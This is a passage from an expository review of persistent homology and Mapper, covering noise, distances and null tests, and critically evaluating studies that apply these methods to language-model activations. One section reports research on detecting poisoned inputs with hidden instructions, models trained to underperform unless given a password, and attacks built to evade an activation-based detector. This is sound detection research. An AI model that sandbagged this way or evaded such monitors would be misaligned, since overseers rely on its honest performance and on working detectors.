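The bottleneck distance measures how much two barcodes differ. A pairing matches each bar in one barcode with a bar in the other, or with a bar of zero length, and its size is the farthest that any endpoint has to move to make the matched bars coincide. The bottleneck distance is the smallest size over all possible pairings.

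If no pairwise distance changes by more than ε, the bottleneck distance between the barcodes before and after the change is at most ε. This is the stability theorem. Cohen-Steiner and colleagues proved the original version in 2007, and Chazal and colleagues gave one for point clouds in 2014. The bound holds because an edge present at scale τ before the change must be present by τ + ε after it, and vice versa, so no hole can appear or vanish more than ε early or late. Removing a bar means moving both ends to its midpoint, so the loop through the seven points, with a persistence of 1.08, can't disappear unless some distance changes by at least 0.54.

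*Persistent Homology* (2025), an introduction to the method, credits this theorem for the method's robustness to noise. But the theorem guarantees only that small changes in the distances produce small changes in the barcode, and adding a single point can be a large change. An eighth point at the centre of the seven-point ring is at distance 1 from all the others, so at scale 1 it forms a triangle with each pair of neighbours. These seven triangles fill the loop, and its persistence falls from 1.08 to 0.13. Adding the overall average to the seven weekday averages would cause this problem.

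The theorem also doesn't establish whether the sample represents the population or how long a bar must be to indicate a real feature. It guarantees little when the noise is small in each coordinate but large in total.

### Noise in many dimensions

Damrich and colleagues placed 1,000 points on a circle of radius 1 in spaces of up to 50 dimensions, and added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. If two points are δ apart before the noise, their expected squared distance in d dimensions afterwards is

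E(Δ²) = δ² + 2σ²d

With σ = 0.25 and d = 50, the noise adds 2 × 0.0625 × 50 = 6.25. The circle contributes at most 4, for two points on opposite sides.

Suppose first that the noise added exactly 6.25 to every squared distance. This would preserve the order of the distances, so the same edges and triangles would appear in the same order, but at larger scales. A loop that appeared at scale b and was filled in at scale e would instead appear at √(b² + 6.25) and be filled in at √(e² + 6.25). For a densely sampled circle, these scales would change from nearly 0 and 1.73 to 2.50 and 3.04, reducing the loop's persistence from 1.73 to 0.54.

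This is the additive shift that does not affect t-SNE. Damrich and colleagues found that t-SNE and UMAP could show the ring in the same noisy data, although t-SNE broke it apart in one run.

In practice the noise adds more to some squared distances than to others. For points that started close together, the amount varies with a standard deviation of σ²√(8d), which is 1.25 in this example. This variation creates spurious loops, and the shortened bar of the real loop has to stand out among them. Damrich and colleagues measure how well it does so with a score,

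s = (p₁ − p₂) / p₁

where p₁ and p₂ are the persistences of the two most persistent loops. A score near 1 means that one loop clearly dominates. They set the score to 0 if every loop dies before reaching 1.25 times its birth scale.

With ordinary Euclidean distances in 50 dimensions, the score fell to zero at a noise level of about σ = 0.2. With σ fixed at 0.25, no persistent loop appeared above about 30 dimensions. The noise leaves the middle of the circle empty in 50 dimensions, but it makes all the distances too similar. In two dimensions, it instead pushes some points into the middle, where they fill the loop early.

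In an activation with 4,096 coordinates, much less noise per coordinate adds the same 6.25: a standard deviation of about 0.028 is enough. That is under 3% of the circle's radius, but across all the coordinates it moves each point by about 1.8. The last column of the table shows how much the amount added varies for points that started close together.

| Dimensions | Noise per coordinate | Average addition to squared distance | Standard deviation of the addition |
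|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 4,096 | 0.0276 | 6.25 | 0.14 |
| 4,096 | 0.083 | 56 | 1.25 |

The second row has the same average effect as the first, so the real loop's bar is about as short, and the 1.25 rule would probably discard it. But the additions vary much less, so the spurious bars should be shorter too, and the real loop may still stand out. To get as much variation as in 50 dimensions, the noise has to reach about 0.083 per coordinate.

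These figures assume equally strong noise in every direction. If most of the unwanted variation lies in a few dozen directions, the first row is a better guide, even for activations with 4,096 coordinates.

In a network's activations, the "noise" is everything else that differs between inputs, and it can be large. For the prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}", differences between days within the ring's plane made up about 24% of the total variance, and directions outside the plane made up 75%. If we rescale the ring to radius 1, the outside directions add an average of 2 × 75/24 ≈ 6.25 to the squared distance between two activations. This happens to be the same amount as in the noisy circle, although part of it comes from clock time, which is not random.

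In *Curse of dimensionality on persistence diagrams*, Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024) proved a more general result. They keep the number of points fixed, add independent noise to every coordinate and let the number of dimensions grow. The points come to resemble the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle. Its corners are all equally far apart, so every edge and triangle appears at the same scale and no loops form. In the noisy cloud, any loops that remain are born at ever larger scales, while their persistence stays bounded.

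The simulation used 500 points from a square with sides of length 2, with noise of 0.003 per coordinate. In 10,000 dimensions, this noise alone puts two points about 0.45 apart. If the 500 points were on an even grid without noise, neighbours would be about 0.09 apart.

### Distances that resist noise

Damrich and colleagues replace the Euclidean distance with distances computed on a graph that links two points if either is among the other's k nearest neighbours. They do this because a point's nearest neighbours can still be informative when all the distances are similar. Using the length of the shortest path between two points helped only modestly, probably because a single wrong link across the circle creates a shortcut. Distances based on random walks worked better, since they take all the links into account.

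One of these is effective resistance. A walker starts at point i and follows a random link at each step. If H_ij is the average number of steps it takes to reach j, the basic version is

R_ij = (H_ij + H_ji) / vol

where vol is the sum of the numbers of links at all the points. In large graphs R_ij approaches 1/d_i + 1/d_j, where d_i is the number of links at i, so it no longer depends on where the two points are. The team therefore uses a corrected version that subtracts these two terms and makes a small adjustment for points that share a link.

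The other is diffusion distance. Two walkers start at i and j and take t steps each, and the distance compares the probabilities of where they end up:

D_ij(t) = √( vol · Σ_m (P_im − P_jm)² / d_m )

where P_im is the probability that a walker from i is at m after t steps. Walkers from the same densely connected region soon have similar probabilities, so their starting points count as close. The two measures are closely related. Damrich and colleagues proved that corrected effective resistance combines the squared diffusion distances for all walk lengths except the very shortest, so its users have to choose k but not t.

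On the noisy circle in 50 dimensions, effective resistance and diffusion distance both gave nearly perfect scores up to about σ = 0.3. They also did better than the alternatives on most of the other simulated shapes. The exception was the torus, where effective resistance only matched Euclidean distance and diffusion distance did poorly, though both improved with more sampled points. No method found a persistent loop on the sphere, which has no loops and served as a negative control.

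They then tested six single-cell datasets that biologists know to contain cycles. The malaria data should have two, one for replication in blood cells and one for transmission between mosquitoes and their hosts. Persistent homology missed them with the ordinary correlation distance, but found both with effective resistance and diffusion distance, with scores above 0.9. Across all six datasets, these random-walk distances scored higher than the alternatives. Some of the most persistent loops were still implausible, which the team noticed only by inspecting the points along each loop.

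This is good evidence that the methods help, but it comes from data where the team knew how many loops to expect. They reported the best settings for each dataset, and a researcher exploring unknown data couldn't identify those settings in the same way. This problem seems modest, since most other settings also did much better than Euclidean distance on the simulated circles. The methods haven't been proven to overcome high-dimensional noise, and they too eventually failed when the team raised the number of dimensions into the thousands.

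The graph also has to be connected, and it may not be when the points form a ring of separate clusters. Suppose there are seven tight clusters of 20 points each and k is 15. Every point's nearest neighbours are then in its own cluster, so the graph splits into seven pieces. Damrich and colleagues assign the same large distance to all pairs of points in different pieces, which removes the order of the clusters around the ring and therefore the loop. A larger k can reconnect the pieces.

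Another drawback is that the scales are no longer distances between activations, so we can't compare a loop's birth with the gaps between clusters. The new measures also aren't true distances. In a chain of three points, the corrected effective resistance between the two ends is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

Hiraoka and colleagues instead propose normalised PCA, which keeps the first s principal components and rescales each to the same variance. They prove that this stops the barcode from drifting ever farther from the original as the number of dimensions grows. The proof assumes Gaussian noise and a known s, the number of dimensions that the noise-free data occupy.

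Even then, the barcode may be wrong. They show that as the number of dimensions grows and the number of points stays fixed, the projected cloud comes to resemble projected noise. The expected squared distance between any two projected noise points is 2s, regardless of how far apart the original points were.

Damrich and colleagues tested PCA in an easier setting, with many more points than dimensions. With the right number of components, it did about as well as effective resistance on the circle but worse on two shapes that were more complicated. Keeping too many components left noise in the data, while keeping too few removed part of the shape. Rescaling the components gave no consistent benefit.

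Projection can also create a loop. Persistent homology run on the second and third principal components of the open sequence from the previous section would find one. Running it on a t-SNE or UMAP map is similarly risky. When UMAP was applied to a noiseless, nearly pinched loop, it left a gap in the outline, and the most persistent loop in the map was then the wrong one.

### Sample size and cost

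The number of dimensions barely affects the running time, because the algorithm uses only the distances between points. The number of points matters far more, because even a thousand points have about 166 million possible triangles and 41 billion possible tetrahedra. The 49,678 web excerpts in the weekday study have about 20 trillion possible triangles.

In Damrich and colleagues' tests, finding the loops in 1,000 points on a circle took about 12 seconds, and 2,000 points took about two minutes. For 1,000 points on a sphere, finding loops took 1.3 seconds, but finding voids as well took more than an hour on average. This may explain why studies often stop at loops, or compute only connected components (H0).

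Most large clouds therefore need subsampling, which affects the barcode. Fewer points leave larger gaps, so loops are born later, and a shape with fine detail may disappear. One option is to compute the distances on the full cloud and then subsample the distance table. Random-walk distances between the remaining points then still reflect links through the discarded ones.

*Denoising Data Reduction Algorithm for Topological Data Analysis* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid to reduce the number of points and a threshold to remove noise. They prove that the result stays close to the true shape if the noise points are scattered uniformly at random, and they validate the method on 3D shapes. The method would be hard to apply directly to activations, because dividing each of 4,096 axes in two already gives 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ cells, so almost every point would have its own cell.

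Repeating the analysis on several subsamples shows how much a barcode depends on which points the researcher kept. Resampling with replacement is less suitable because it duplicates points, which lowers the effective sample size.

Cycle matching, a more elaborate approach, checks whether the same loop reappears in different resamples. Damrich and colleagues tried it on the noisy circle in 50 dimensions with three resamples. For σ above 0.1, the loop that reappeared most strongly was never the real one with Euclidean distances, but always was with diffusion distance. So a loop can recur across resamples without being real, and the choice of distance still matters. Cycle matching was also about 450 times slower than their own method.

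### Testing a bar against null data

Even random points produce loops, so a bar's length means little without a comparison. The simplest test chooses a statistic, such as the persistence of the longest H1 bar, and computes it for B simulated clouds with no loop. *Filtering through a topological lens* (2025) does this for signals, using simulated white noise, and defines the p-value as

p = (number of simulated values above the observed one) / B

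If none of 99 simulations gives a value above the observed one, dividing that count (0) by the number of simulations, B, gives p = 0, which overstates the evidence. A common correction adds 1 to both the count and B, which gives p = 1/100 = 0.01.

*On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams* (2022) instead gives each bar its own p-value, based on a conjecture that noise bars follow a universal distribution. This avoids simulating a new null distribution for every dataset, but the p-values are valid only if the conjecture holds for the data. Testing each bar also requires a correction for multiple tests, since 1,000 noise bars tested at the 5% level would give about 50 false positives.

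The choice of null data determines what a small p-value means. For a suspected ring, a reasonable null is a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance as the activations, which is a round blob with no hole in the plane of the ring. A much more persistent loop in the real data would be evidence against the blob, but seven separate clusters arranged in a circle would also pass the test. To support a continuous ring, the null has to include clusters arranged this way.

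Kalinowski (2026), in *Calibrated Persistent Homology Tests for High-dimensional Collapse Detection*, tests whether a cloud has collapsed towards a lower-dimensional set. He sets the cutoffs using a broad range of clouds that haven't collapsed, so the test depends less on any one null model.

Comparing two networks or layers requires a different test. *Hypothesis Testing for Topological Data Analysis* (2013) tests the null hypothesis that two groups of persistence diagrams come from the same distribution. This requires several point clouds from each network. With only one diagram from a trained network and one from an untrained network, we can't tell whether they differ by more than the usual variation between samples.

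### Mapper

Mapper summarises a cloud as a graph of overlapping clusters. Topaz (2026), in *A Null Model for Assessing Mapper-Based Subtype Claims*, describes the algorithm in four steps:

1. Choose a filter function, which assigns a number to each point, such as its coordinate on the first principal component. Cover the range of these numbers with overlapping intervals.
2. For each interval, collect the points whose filter values fall inside it.
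3. Cluster each of these sets separately, using distances in the original space. Each cluster becomes a node.
4. Draw an edge between two nodes if their clusters share a point.

Mapper clusters points in the original space, so it can separate points that the filter alone would mix together. But the user has to choose the filter, the number of intervals, their overlap, and a clustering method with its own settings.

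The seven-point ring shows how much the clustering cutoff can matter. Suppose the ring has one point at the far right, the filter is the horizontal coordinate, and the three intervals are −0.90 to 0.30, −0.55 to 0.65 and −0.20 to 1.00. Within each interval, points belong to the same cluster if they are connected by a chain of links, each shorter than the cutoff. The middle interval contains two points at the top of the ring and two at the bottom, which form one, two or four clusters depending on the cutoff.

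| Cutoff | Nodes | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11 | Seven separate pieces |
| 0.9 | 4 | A loop |
| 1.6 | 3 | A line |

The loop appears for every cutoff between 0.87 and 1.56. Reporting this range would be more informative than showing a single graph and bring Mapper closer to persistent homology. A full check would also vary the filter and the intervals. Topaz cites a proof that for any dataset and any target graph, some choice of Mapper settings produces that graph.

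Topaz also surveyed thirteen analyses in ten published Mapper studies, and only one compared its graph with null data. That analysis drew its null data from independent Gaussian coordinates with equal variance, which form a roughly spherical cloud. Topaz objects that real data are usually elongated, and that elongation alone can produce apparent subtypes. Points at opposite ends of a single elongated cloud have different average features, so if Mapper divides the cloud along its length, the groups will differ even though the data contain no separate populations.

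Shuffling the group labels doesn't solve the problem. Topaz proved that in large samples the differences between shuffled groups shrink to zero, so the real groups always look significant, even when there are no subtypes. He proposes simulating Gaussian data with the same covariance as the real data and rerunning the whole analysis on each simulated dataset. To compute his test statistic, he divides the features into two fixed halves, averages each half within each group, and takes the largest difference between any two groups.

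He applied the test to Mapper analyses of breast cancer, brain tumours, votes in the US Congress and basketball players. Two initially looked significant, but only because of outlier groups, which can easily dominate a statistic based on the largest difference. After he accounted for these, none of the four was significant at the 5% level.

The datasets may still contain subtypes, since the statistic can miss groups that differ in ways other than their averages. A Gaussian null can also mislead if the data come from one heavy-tailed or skewed population. But the results suggest that separate groups in a Mapper graph are weak evidence of distinct types unless they exceed what the data's covariance can produce. Testing a claim about a loop or a branch with the same simulations would require a statistic that measures that feature.

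## Topological studies of network activations

Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019) applied persistent homology to image classifiers in *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*. For each image, they built a graph of the network's neurons rather than a point cloud, with stronger links where more activation flowed. They reported that adversarial images, which contain small changes that fool the network, alter the main structures that the original image activates. Purvine and colleagues (2022) used point clouds. They measured distances between the barcodes of different layers and drew Mapper graphs to see how each layer organises the image classes. The barcode distances and Mapper graphs both need the checks from the previous section, because two barcodes can differ only in scale, and Mapper can split a single elongated cloud.

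Studies of language models use larger point clouds and more elaborate descriptors, so it matters more whether a simpler measurement would have given the same result.

### Following loops from layer to layer

A transformer produces one cloud per layer, and comparing two layers' barcodes can't show whether a loop in one is the same loop as in the other. Zigzag persistence can. Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, used it in three steps:

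1. At each layer, link every prompt's activation to its k nearest neighbours, and fill triangles and higher-dimensional shapes as in the Vietoris–Rips complex.
2. For each pair of adjacent layers, collect the links and triangles that occur in both. This intersection is part of both layers' complexes, so it connects them.
3. Follow each loop through the sequence of layers and intersections. Its birth and death are now layers instead of distances.

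Suppose four prompts lie at the corners of a square and k is 2. Each corner links to the two adjacent ones, which makes a loop. If the next layer doubles all the distances, the links and the loop stay the same. If the layer after that squeezes the square into a narrow diamond, the two corners that are now close together also become neighbours. This creates two triangles that fill the loop, so the loop dies at the third layer.

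Nearest-neighbour links depend only on the order of the distances, so rescaling the cloud or adding a constant to every squared distance does not change them. This is an advantage over ordinary barcodes, but a loop is less informative here. With 500 prompts and k = 4, every layer has at least 1,000 links, and so at least 501 independent cycles before triangles fill some of them. Even a random cloud would have hundreds, so the useful information is how long the loops last.

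Gardinazzi and colleagues studied four models with 32 layers each (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B), using the last token of each prompt. They averaged over 16 sets of 500 prompts and chose k = 4 because it gave the most loops. Their main measure is the proportion of loops at layer ℓ that survive as far as layer m:

Z(ℓ, m) = (loops alive at every layer from ℓ to m) / (loops alive at ℓ)

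They then average this over m, weighting each layer by |ℓ − m|^α. A negative α emphasises nearby layers and a positive α emphasises distant ones.

They describe four phases. In the first layers, many short-lived loops appear, which means the prompts change neighbours quickly. Loops that form in the middle layers last the longest. The arrangement then stays fairly stable, with small adjustments, until near the end. In the last two or three layers, many new loops appear and old ones vanish, perhaps because the network is preparing its output. The curves looked similar for other datasets and for models with up to 70 billion parameters, though the curves for computer code differed somewhat in the middle layers.

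The weighting produces part of the evidence for the second phase. A middle layer is at most 16 layers from any other, while the first and last layers are 31 apart, and fewer loops survive that far. Even if every loop had the same 90% chance of surviving each step in either direction, the measure with α = 2 would be 0.30 at layer 16 and only 0.11 at layers 1 and 32. A peak in the middle is therefore weak evidence that the middle layers are special. Comparisons at the same layer don't have this problem, and neither does the steady rise the team found with α = −1.

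In one such comparison, Gardinazzi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each prompt, which destroys its meaning but keeps its vocabulary. Short-lived loops appeared about as often as with the original prompts, so the early rearrangement doesn't seem to depend on coherent text. Survival fell in the second half of the network, so the later stability does seem to depend partly on coherent text.

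The study did not test an untrained network. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so adjacent layers have similar activations whatever the weights are. If the running vector also grows with depth, each addition changes it proportionally less, and survival could rise without training. It would also have been useful to report a simpler measure, the proportion of each prompt's nearest neighbours that stay the same from one layer to the next.

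In a small demonstration, the team gave Mistral 7B twelve prompts of the form "Four months from [MONTH] is" and used k = 2 neighbours. A prominent loop lasted from layer 5 to layer 14 at the month name, and another lasted from layer 21 to layer 32 at the last token, where the answer should form. The layers of the second loop roughly match the finding of Feucht and colleagues that a circle of answers in Llama-3.1-8B became reliable only at layers 22 to 25. However, twelve points with two neighbours each always have at least twelve links, and so at least one cycle. A loop is therefore good evidence of a calendar only if the months follow their usual order around it.

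### The layer-pruning test

Gardinazzi and colleagues also removed blocks of five adjacent layers and measured accuracy on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Accuracy fell almost to chance when they removed early layers, but it fell only a little when they removed layers after the middle, unless the block was near the end of the network. The result of this intervention is consistent with the idea that the later layers make only small adjustments.

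They then turned the idea into a pruning rule that removes every layer whose average survival (weighted towards nearby layers) is within 10% of the maximum. They compared it with two existing methods that remove the layers whose input and output are most similar. These two methods chose the same layers as each other. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | Layers removed by zigzag | Layers removed by similarity | Full model | After zigzag | After similarity |
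|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20–27 | 21–28 | 45.7% | 37.4% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20–28 | 20–28 | 65.1% | 53.4% | 53.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 20–29 | 19–28 | 62.4% | 53.2% | 38.2% |

The two methods select the same layers to remove in Llama 3 and blocks shifted by one layer in the other models, including Pythia. Shifting the block by one layer changed Mistral's accuracy by 15 points in favour of zigzag and Llama 2's by nearly 7 points against it, so these results are weak evidence of which method is better. The angle between a layer's input and output does provide a baseline, since it selects almost the same layers as tracking thousands of loops.

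### Barcode statistics and "topological compression"

Other studies analyse each layer separately and compare clouds from different inputs. In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of six models (3.8 to 70 billion parameters) on clean inputs and on "poisoned" inputs, which contain a hidden instruction. At each of five layers, they drew 64 subsamples of 4,096 last-token activations from each condition and computed a barcode for each.

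Barcodes contain different numbers of bars, while a classifier needs a list of fixed length. Fay and colleagues therefore reduced each barcode to 41 statistics. They took five quantities (the deaths of H0 bars, and the births, deaths, persistences and birth-to-death ratios of H1 bars) and computed the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and three quartiles of each, which gives 35 numbers. The other six are the number of bars, their total persistence and their persistent entropy, for H0 and H1. If bar i has length ℓ_i and p_i = ℓ_i / Σℓ_j, persistent entropy is

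E = −Σ p_i ln p_i

which is highest when all the bars have the same length.

Many of these statistics are correlated, so the team removed any that correlated above 0.5 with one they had kept. This left four to nine statistics per layer for Mistral 7B. A logistic regression on the remaining statistics labelled every test subsample correctly at every tested layer of all six models. The two most influential statistics were the mean death of the H0 bars and the number of H1 bars.

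Poisoned inputs typically gave a higher mean H0 death and fewer loops, which appeared at larger scales and lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this topological compression, a slightly confusing name because the points themselves are farther apart.

Mean H0 death rose in all six models. The number of loops fell consistently in four models, but rose at the last layer of Phi-3-mini and showed no clear trend in Llama 3 70B. Loops lasted longer in every model except Mixtral, where the pattern reversed at the last layer.

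A second experiment used versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that the team had trained to answer wrongly unless the prompt contained a password. The classifier again made no errors, but the direction of the difference reversed at Mistral's last layer. Loops there had appeared 14.7 units later for poisoned inputs than for clean ones in the first experiment, but in the password experiment they appeared 14.6 units earlier when the model was underperforming than when it was answering properly. Both experiments show that the conditions differ, but they don't support Fay and colleagues' description of a signature of adversarial influence that is consistent across both attacks.

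### Whole subsamples and single activations

Fay and colleagues compared their classifier with several linear ones, including linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a support vector machine (SVM) and logistic regression. These are the results for Mistral 7B:

| Layer | LDA | SVM | Logistic regression | Barcode statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
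| 16, 24 and 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| What each classifier labels | one activation | one activation | one activation | 4,096 activations together |

They conclude that the barcode statistics generally do better, particularly in early layers. But the accuracies aren't comparable, because the linear classifiers have to label each activation from that activation alone, whereas the topological classifier is given thousands of activations known to come from the same condition (see the last row of the table).

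Averaging many activations can make poisoned inputs much easier to distinguish from clean ones, even without topology. Suppose each activation gives one normally distributed number with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0.1 higher for poisoned inputs than for clean ones. The best threshold labels 52% of single activations correctly. The average of 4,096 independent activations has a standard deviation of 1/√4,096 = 1/64, so the same gap is 6.4 standard deviations wide, and the best threshold is right 99.9% of the time.

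A fair baseline would also give the linear classifier whole subsamples, for example by averaging its predictions over all 4,096 activations. Since logistic regression classified 87% of single activations correctly at layer 1, the average would almost certainly give the correct label. Even on single activations, LDA's 99.5% accuracy amounts to about 3 errors in 600.

The subsamples also overlap. Drawing 64 subsamples of 4,096 activations gives 262,144 activations per condition, but the dataset has only about 62,000 examples. Each activation therefore appears in at least four subsamples on average, and some will be in both the training and the test set. The overlap probably didn't produce the perfect scores, because 30 subsamples of 100 activations were already enough at later layers, and those would overlap much less.

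Topological descriptors can label a single input if the point cloud comes from that input alone. *TIPS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats the tokens of a single question as a point cloud and uses seven barcode statistics to detect questions that are ambiguous or have no valid answer. Across eight models, its average score (macro-F1, which counts every class equally) was 78.6%, against 75.5% for the strongest baseline. On a harder nine-class task, the scores were 39.4% and 36.6%. These gains of about three points seem a more realistic guide to what such descriptors add than the perfect scores for whole subsamples. Question length is one possible confounder, since the number of points affects the spacing between them.

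### Mean H0 death measures dispersion

The H0 bars have the same lengths as the edges of the minimum spanning tree, so the mean H0 death measures how far apart neighbouring activations are and rises whenever the whole cloud expands.

The loop statistics suggest that much of the reported difference is a shift of the barcode to larger scales. At the last layer of Mistral 7B, loops in the poisoned clouds appeared 14.7 units later on average and filled in 15.1 units later, but lasted only 0.3 units longer.

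Fay and colleagues also tested attacks from a public competition, some of which people had designed to evade an activation-based detector. These are the results for layer 16 of Mistral 7B:

| Statistic | Clean | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Number of H0 bars | 64 | 50 |
| Mean H0 death | 55.4 | 51.7 |
| Median H0 death | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| Number of loops | 12 | 4 |
| Median loop birth | 69.4 | 84.9 |
| Median loop death | 71.6 | 86.2 |

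The mean and the median H0 death moved in opposite directions. Fay and colleagues attribute this to a few components in the attack data that merged at very small scales, and they consider the median more reliable. A more serious problem is that the clouds seem to have contained different numbers of distinct points, since each point starts one H0 bar and the counts were 64 and 50. A smaller sample usually has fewer loops, and they appear at larger scales, even if nothing else has changed.

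The loops are also very short-lived. The median death is 1.03 times the median birth in the clean data and 1.02 times in the attack data. Damrich and colleagues' cutoff of 1.25 would probably discard nearly all of these loops. Nearly equidistant points produce many such loops by chance, so their births and deaths again mostly measure the spacing between points.

The difference could still be real. Poisoned activations may well be more dispersed, which could be useful to know. But total variance, average length and the mean distance to the nearest neighbour are simpler measures of dispersion, and the team didn't compare the barcode statistics with any of them.

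An analysis in the paper's appendix measured the mean cosine distance between pairs of vectors that record how each activation differs from a baseline pass. This distance was usually higher for poisoned inputs in the deeper layers, so a similar spread appears in a statistic that uses no topology. Cosine distance ignores length, so longer vectors can't explain this part of the result.

The spread could also come from the inputs, because the hidden instructions came from several collections and may make the poisoned texts more varied. Adding equally varied but harmless instructions to the clean inputs would control for this.

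### The argument for higher-order features

Fay and colleagues say that their descriptors complement linear methods and that classification isn't their main goal. A linear classifier can separate the two conditions without showing how the point clouds differ, so they use the topological classifier to find descriptors that show the differences. They add that barcode statistics can be compared across models, whereas a sparse autoencoder's feature directions are specific to one set of weights.

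This is a reasonable answer to an objection about accuracy, but it makes the simple baselines more important. If "the activations are farther apart" explains the same difference as a list of barcode statistics, it is the better description. The scale of activations may also vary greatly between models, so unless we rescale the clouds, we can compare only the direction of a change in mean H0 death.

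They also argue that the prominence of mean H0 death doesn't show that loops (H1) are unimportant, because H0 and H1 statistics correlate strongly and theory connects the deaths of H0 bars with the births of H1 bars. Mean H0 death may therefore represent a group of related statistics, some of which describe loops.

The correlation could equally mean that the loops carry no information beyond the spacing. Training one classifier on the H0 statistics and another on both the H0 and H1 statistics could test this. With subsamples of 4,096 activations, the first classifier would probably already be perfect, so smaller subsamples would make the test more informative.

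Of the statistics, the number of loops is the most likely to measure something beyond dispersion. It was among the most influential, and rescaling a cloud doesn't change it. But it may still depend on how the variance is spread over different directions, which is part of the covariance. A suitable null model would be two Gaussian clouds with the same covariances as the clean and poisoned activations. If these differed in their number of loops by as much as the real clouds, the number of loops would add no information beyond the covariance.

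The study's neuron-level analysis has stronger controls. For each input, it plots each neuron as a point, with its activation in one layer on the horizontal axis and its activation in the next layer on the vertical axis. Adjacent layers have similar activations, so the points lie close to a diagonal. Fay and colleagues computed the total persistence of the loops in these point clouds for 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned inputs.

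In Mistral 7B, clean inputs had the higher total in the early layers and poisoned inputs did after about layer 12. Llama 3 8B showed a similar crossover at about layer 15 or later, but in Phi-3-mini clean inputs stayed higher throughout. A difference between clean and poisoned inputs remained after the team rescaled each layer's activations to mean 0 and variance 1, so scale alone can't explain it. It disappeared when they shuffled the neurons, which shows that the pairing of each neuron with itself in the next layer matters.

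Shuffling also destroys the ordinary correlation between the two layers, so a correlation coefficient might show the same difference as the loops. It would be a simple baseline to add.

The team also proposes finding informative layers without labels, by choosing those where a statistic varies most across all inputs. Across the layers of Mistral 7B, the variance of total H1 persistence had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the difference between clean and poisoned inputs. Part of this correlation is automatic, because combining two equally large groups whose averages differ by Δ adds Δ²/4 to the overall variance. A layer with a large difference will therefore tend to have a large variance.

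### Simple baselines during fine-tuning

Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, used the same family of barcode statistics but tested several of the missing baselines. They fine-tuned TinyLlama-1.1B, Gemma-3-1B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B on responses that people had preferred for helpfulness, harmlessness or a mixture of both. They recorded last-token activations at five layers of each saved checkpoint, using the same 250 prompts of each type.

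The Wasserstein distance between the H1 barcodes of successive checkpoints was used to measure the speed of change. It resembles the bottleneck distance but combines the movements of all the bars instead of using only the largest movement. The distance rose early in training, peaked and then fell. In 11 of the 12 combinations of four models and three kinds of training data, the first third of training contained significantly more of the total change than it did when the checkpoints were shuffled.

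Malhotra and colleagues then measured the movement of the cloud's centre, its total variance and the mean distance between pairs of points. All three showed the same early burst, so we don't need topology to detect it. In Gemma, the centre's movement and the total variance had settled by about step 35, while the barcodes continued to change. They conclude that persistent homology is not redundant with these simpler measures.

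The longer tail does show that the activations were still moving relative to one another, but averaging the activations is a poor way to detect this. If each of 250 activations moved one unit in an independent random direction, their centre would typically move only 1/√250 ≈ 0.06 units. The mean distance the activations moved between checkpoints would be a better baseline, because movements in opposite directions wouldn't cancel. If it had the same long tail, the barcodes would add little.

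For comparison, Malhotra and colleagues also analysed a Gaussian cloud with the same number of points and dimensions. It had about 238 loops and an H0 persistent entropy of about 5.07, close to the values in the fine-tuned models. Their subsamples have 160 points and therefore 159 finite H0 bars, so the highest possible entropy is ln 159 ≈ 5.07. The random cloud is at this maximum because its points are almost equidistant, which makes all the bars nearly equal in length. We can therefore learn little about a network from an entropy near 5.07. Malhotra and colleagues accept this and rely on how the statistics change together.

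H0 entropy fell during fine-tuning in the three base models and rose in Phi-3-mini, which had already been instruction-tuned. One proposed explanation is that the direction of the change depends on the model's starting point. This is plausible, but Phi-3-mini was the only instruction-tuned model, so any other difference between it and the base models could be the cause.

They also report that different training data leave different topological signatures. At the end of training, a few H1 statistics in Gemma differed between two of the datasets by one to two standard deviations. But each model had only one full run per dataset, so we can't tell how much two runs on the same data would differ. They repeated the early part of training with three random seeds for three of the models, and there the datasets were indistinguishable, with p-values between 0.92 and 0.998. This negative result applies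 only to the early burst, so repeated runs are still needed to test the differences at the end of training.

They also warn against treating overlapping subsamples as independent, which applies to earlier studies too. They draw 64 subsamples of 160 points from the same 250, so any two share about 102 points on average. When they treated these subsamples as independent, the p-values became far too small, so they average the 64 into a single measurement and report effect sizes.

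The comparison with behaviour is suggestive at most. The three base models continued to refuse only about 2–3% of harmful requests, although their barcodes changed. A more sensitive measure, based on next-token probabilities, showed that their outputs were also changing. The topological change peaked one checkpoint before the output change in five of nine cases, and at the same checkpoint in the other four. Checkpoints were only five steps apart, so the lead is small and may not be real.

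### Baselines and untrained networks

The table lists the comparisons that bear on the topological results.

| Study | Simpler statistics | Shuffled or random data | Untrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardinazzi and colleagues | Layer similarity, for pruning only | Shuffled tokens | No |
| Fay and colleagues | Cosine distance, for difference vectors; linear classifiers, on single activations | Shuffled neurons, in the neuron-level analysis only | No |
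| Malhotra and colleagues | Movement of the centre, variance, mean pairwise distance | Shuffled checkpoints; Gaussian cloud | No |

A network with random weights still maps different texts to different activations. If its poisoned activations were also more dispersed than its clean ones, the signature that Fay and colleagues found would describe the texts at least as much as the trained model. This is a real possibility, because their classifier was already perfect at layer 1 of Mistral 7B, after very little processing.

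For fine-tuning, the corresponding control is a run on scrambled responses. An early burst in that run would suggest that any large enough update rearranges the activations, whatever the model is learning.

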